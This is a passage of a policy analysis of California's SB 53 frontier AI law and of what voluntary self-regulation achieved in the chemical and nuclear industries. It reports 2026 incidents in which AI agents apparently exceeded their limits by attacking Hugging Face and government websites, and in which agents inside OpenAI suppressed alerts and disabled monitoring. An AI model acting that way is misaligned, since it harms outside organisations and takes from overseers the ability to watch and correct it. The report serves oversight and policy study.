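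Gallagher's inference is plausible but unproven. A developer can also raise a model's scores on reasoning tests by giving it more computing power to answer each question, without retraining it. If Google did this, its first answer was accurate, but its framework still called for new evaluations because performance had risen so much.

Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, if the additional tests took place before launch. It had a weaker defence for publishing nothing about them. SB 53 separately requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Gallagher is right about the newer model, and its training took enough compute to count as frontier, the missing report would be a clearer breach than any departure from Google's framework. No official finding is known, and Google's own account is still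 the only public evidence of what it tested and when.

### What the agent incidents revealed about reporting

The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of the reporting duties. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) says SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents. Loss of control, for example, usually counts only if it causes death or injury.

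The table applies the Act's definition to four incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The descriptions come from International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The last column is an interpretation of the statute, not a ruling.

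| Incident | What reportedly happened | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government websites, June | Models obtained non-public data | Probably not, without death or injury |
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents attacked its systems over some two and a half days | Probably not, without death or injury |
| US securities regulator and Census Bureau websites, disclosed in September | Agents interacted with the sites in unexpected ways | Probably not |
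| OpenAI's own monitoring, disclosed in October | Agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Possibly, if an agent deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. By November it had told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This was more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The public learned the figure from the attorney general's lawsuit, while SB 53's reporting system had published nothing. OpenAI may have reported some of the cases to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no way of knowing.

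Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI reported, and not all of them were confirmed attacks on outsiders. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have.

European rules did not ensure full reporting either. The scope of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is unclear. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. Both US and European regulators had required incident reports, but their rules did not clearly cover the kind of incident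 that then occurred.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

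The complaint makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. News accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, and there were no known enforcement actions under the Act in its first eleven months.

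Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. Under them, he did not have to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident or that OpenAI had broken its framework. He could also ask a court to make the company change its practices and surrender profits, while SB 53 provides mainly for fines.

He requested fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who had read a misleading safety claim, the fines would total $2.5 billion for each entity.

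In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta's account is accurate, the state still lacked reliable information about what was happening at one of the largest developers it regulates after ten months of mandatory transparency.

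### Other reasons for the same changes

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that these five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The other four companies it graded, which are Chinese or French, had no full published framework. Because the American companies already had frameworks, neither this contrast nor a comparison of developers before and after January 2026 is enough to credit SB 53 with the difference.

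Developers also had three months to prepare between the signing of SB 53 and the date it took effect. If a company improved its framework in the autumn of 2025 because the law was coming, a simple before-and-after comparison would treat that improvement as having happened without the law.

The effects of European law are even harder to separate from those of SB 53. The EU's duties began only five months before California's, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both jurisdictions. That framework covers harmful manipulation, which is one of the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice but not one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the EU's rules are probably the reason the new document covers manipulation.

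The summer's incidents also changed behaviour, and their influence is easier to trace than the law's. After the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also notified affected organisations, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. OpenAI presented these steps as a response to the attack, though it had already been subject to SB 53 for more than six months.

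The timing of Google's reports is slight evidence that the Act has changed what developers do. In 2025, Google took 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026, it published the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro about a week after the Deep Think update. But this is one pair of releases from one company, and the comparison is valid only if the later card described the model behind Deep Think.

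SB 53 has also removed some of the companies' discretion over which models count as frontier models. In 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier one. The Act defines frontier models by training compute, regardless of what the company thinks of their abilities.

The Act may also have kept developers from cutting back on safety practices, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it. A developer under commercial pressure, for example, might have stopped publishing safety results in 2026 if the law had allowed it. Better evidence of the Act's effect would be an internal record showing that a company ran a test, delayed a release or kept a safeguard because its lawyers said it had to, but no such case is publicly known.

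### California's proposed changes

The incidents have also changed what California wants from the law. When SB 53 passed, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks". In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make companies report various kinds of loss of control, including hacks like that summer's.

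The recommendations he released on November 18 address several of the first year's failings, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for every AI company, so a developer could no longer comply with the law just by following a vague framework. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. If that rule had applied in February, someone outside OpenAI could have examined how the company interpreted its Preparedness Framework before GPT-5.3-Codex reached customers.

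## What did voluntary programmes achieve in other industries?

The American chemical industry offers better evidence than AI on what voluntary programmes achieve. The first White House pledge on AI dates from 2023, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The largest American AI developers have signed most of the same pledges, which leaves few comparable companies outside them. In the chemical industry, some companies joined voluntary programmes while others stayed out, and since 1987 manufacturers have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed toxic chemical their plants release. Researchers have used those reports to test whether members cut their releases faster than non-members. The results on pollution are mostly disappointing, though one programme seems to have prevented accidents.

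### Selection bias

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members may differ from non-members before it begins. Suppose five plants each emit 50 tonnes of pollution a year and five others each emit 100. If only the five cleaner plants join a programme that changes nothing, members will emit half as much as non-members. Attributing that difference to the programme would be an error caused by selection bias.

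Comparing changes over time avoids that mistake but can still credit the programme with cuts that members would have made anyway. If the clean plants had already ordered equipment that would cut their emissions to 40 tonnes, members would report a 20% fall and non-members none.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. If the dirty plants joined instead, and the programme made them cut emissions from 100 tonnes to 90, members would still emit nearly twice as much as non-members.

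An industry's own figures rarely show whether a voluntary programme worked. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports in *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* that members of its programme cut hazardous air pollutants by 6%. Without the same figure for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

### Responsible Care and pollution

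The association set up that programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. Every company in the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

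The codes mostly concerned procedures, and each company set its own targets for results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a solvent, or by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a self-assessment each year, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

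*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on about 1,500 companies and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

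*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes problems that might explain what went wrong, including adverse selection, where poor performers join to hide their record, and moral hazard, where members adopt the rules on paper but avoid the work. Both are easier when nobody checks whether members comply.

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production rather than to Responsible Care, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry responded that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

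King and Lenox had stronger evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement than that membership slowed it. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) overstate the study's result by listing it among those that found voluntary programmes counter-productive.

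In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed selection bias by looking for factors that affected whether a company joined but not how much the plant being studied polluted. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey made Dow Chemical more likely to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana would join for reasons unrelated to its own emissions. They compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001.

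In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, membership had no clear average effect on air pollution per employee. The likely range was from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, and the programme produced a statistically clear reduction at only about 1% of members' plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Over the same years, pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year.

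The method fails if improvements spread within a company, for instance if Dow installs in Louisiana a technique it developed for New Jersey. Statistical checks found no sign of this, though they cannot rule it out. The two versions' results differ widely, so the 15.9% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Neither version found the average reduction that the programme was supposed to deliver.

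### Responsible Care and accidents

The programme looks much better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

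Accidents may differ from pollution because of who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If the same is true in AI, a voluntary programme might do more to prevent the theft of a developer's models than to prevent the models from harming people outside the company.

The data in both studies end in 2001. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the association made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005, so the findings apply to Responsible Care when members still assessed themselves.

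### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 agreed. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) explains that the EPA offered publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information. Companies did not have to accept individual numerical targets and could drop out without penalty. The EPA said the country reached the 50% goal a year early.

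The fall in toxic releases under the EPA's 33/50 programme does not by itself show that the programme worked. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that countries were already phasing out two of the programme's 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone-protection treaty. The 1988 baseline also let companies claim credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed.

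The first major evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in American chemical companies' toxic releases from 1991 to 1993, after correcting for selection. Joining reduced companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. A review of programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, summarised in *Resources* (2007), found effects of between zero and 28%, with 33/50 at the top of the range.

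In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) disagreed. (This is Neha Khanna, not Madhu Khanna, who wrote the 1999 study and both of the Bi and Khanna studies.) They examined companies from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join in 1991, and concluded that the fall in releases up to 1995 was a trend independent of the programme. The programme's apparent benefit disappeared once they accounted for cuts made before it began and for changes that affected all companies over time.

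Both studies counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants had joined. Bi and Khanna counted 5,832 plants belonging to participating companies, of which only 1,033 had joined. If the programme worked only at those plants, a company-wide average might not show it.

Studies with better data still disagreed about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program reduced toxic releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, and found that plants with a commitment of their own cut releases no more than those without one. But the result would be the same if parent companies cut releases at all their plants after joining. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, also included plants whose parent companies had not joined, and found that participants' releases fell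 faster.

The programme may well have helped at some plants. But more than a decade after the first study, economists still disagreed about whether it had worked, even though they had a clear target, a fixed baseline and compulsory reporting to work with.

### Weak goals and stronger incentives

Other programmes have a similar record. Nicole Darnall and co-author Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found disappointing performance overall, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall partly blamed weak goals. A member can meet a programme's requirements and still do less than a non-member with a harder target of its own.

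When incentives were stronger, many more companies took part, but each achieved only slightly more. In Denmark, energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement got back nearly all of a carbon tax, and had to repay the rebate if they broke the agreement. Studies estimated the resulting reductions at 2% to 8%, while the typical effect across the energy and climate programmes that Resources covered was about 5%.

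In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to study which companies keep a promise to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because some had done so only to make the threat go away.

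Plants with a poor record of obeying the law, where self-policing was needed most, were also significantly less likely to keep their promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing could not replace traditional enforcement. One weakness of the study is that regulators do not pick at random which plants to watch, so closely watched plants may differ in ways that the data do not capture.

### Nuclear power's self-regulator

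The usual example of a successful voluntary programme is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced operators to inspect its members' reactors. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a transformation in nuclear safety and credits self-regulation with much of it.

Rees's case is harder to test than those in the chemical studies. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list all 26 of the country's nuclear utilities as members. With no non-members for comparison, researchers cannot easily separate INPO's effect from that of stricter government rules or growing experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost every company joins at once. The same problem arises when nearly all the leading AI developers sign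 a pledge on the same day.

INPO could also rely on penalties that Responsible Care lacked. Under federal law, nuclear plants in effect insure one another, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the government's inspectors, says a plant that refused INPO's inspections would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

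The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also order a reactor to close. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Some critics thought the NRC was a rather weak regulator. The Project on Government Oversight found in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that some high-priority safety issues had remained open at the NRC for nearly 20 years. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of a discussion, reported concerns that events of the past year had challenged the NRC's independence. Ellis himself wrote that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

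### How frontier AI compares

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists three features of effective programmes: advocacy groups or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, someone impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear case adds two more conditions, a small membership and weak competition. The table applies the main conditions to AI, using the companies' pledges and the laws in force in December 2026.

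| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 | About 180 | About five leading American developers |
| Weak competition | Yes, because of government regulation | No | No |
| Checks by someone other than the company | Inspections by INPO, backed by the NRC | Not required | Some access for evaluators, at the companies' invitation; compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 |
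| Penalties for poor performance | Loss of insurance, or closure by the NRC | Expulsion, never used | None under the White House accord; limited fines under state laws |
| Regulator that can stop dangerous work | Yes | Not for breaking the codes | In the EU, but not under the state frontier laws |

The small number of American AI developers is the condition that most favours voluntary commitments, because each can easily notice when another breaks a promise. But an AI developer that stops work may lose its place to a rival, whereas nuclear utilities faced so little competition that they lost few customers by sharing a safety lesson or shutting down for repairs.

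METR's staff inside Anthropic have a role somewhat like that of INPO's inspectors, but the US has no AI equivalent of the NRC to which they could take a bad report. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Outsiders are increasingly well informed about AI, but they currently have no sanctions to impose.

The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a legal threat exists, but officials had published no standard that Anthropic could have met to avoid the order. A threat encourages safety only if it is smaller for safer companies. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that companies would be more likely to keep their pledges under steady supervision than after a sudden threat that produces a new pledge.

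The developers would struggle to impose penalties on one another. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits what a trade association can do to members that break its rules, and AI companies have raised a similar worry about coordinating on safety. They also have nothing like the nuclear industry's shared insurance, so if OpenAI loses a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, its competitors will not have to pay part of the damages.

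Companies in an industry share a reputation, which can motivate them to act. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on members only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. However, King and Lenox warn that an association can protect a reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem. Membership can also be a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful, and companies can cite it in their defence in court after an accident. California's new credential for AI verifiers carries some of that risk, and it will protect the public only if the state refuses it to lenient verifiers.

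AI also lacks a counterpart to the EPA's public record of toxic releases. King and Lenox thought their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries, which measure and publish far less. California's filings are confidential and its incident figures are anonymised, so researchers will not be able to use them to compare developers.
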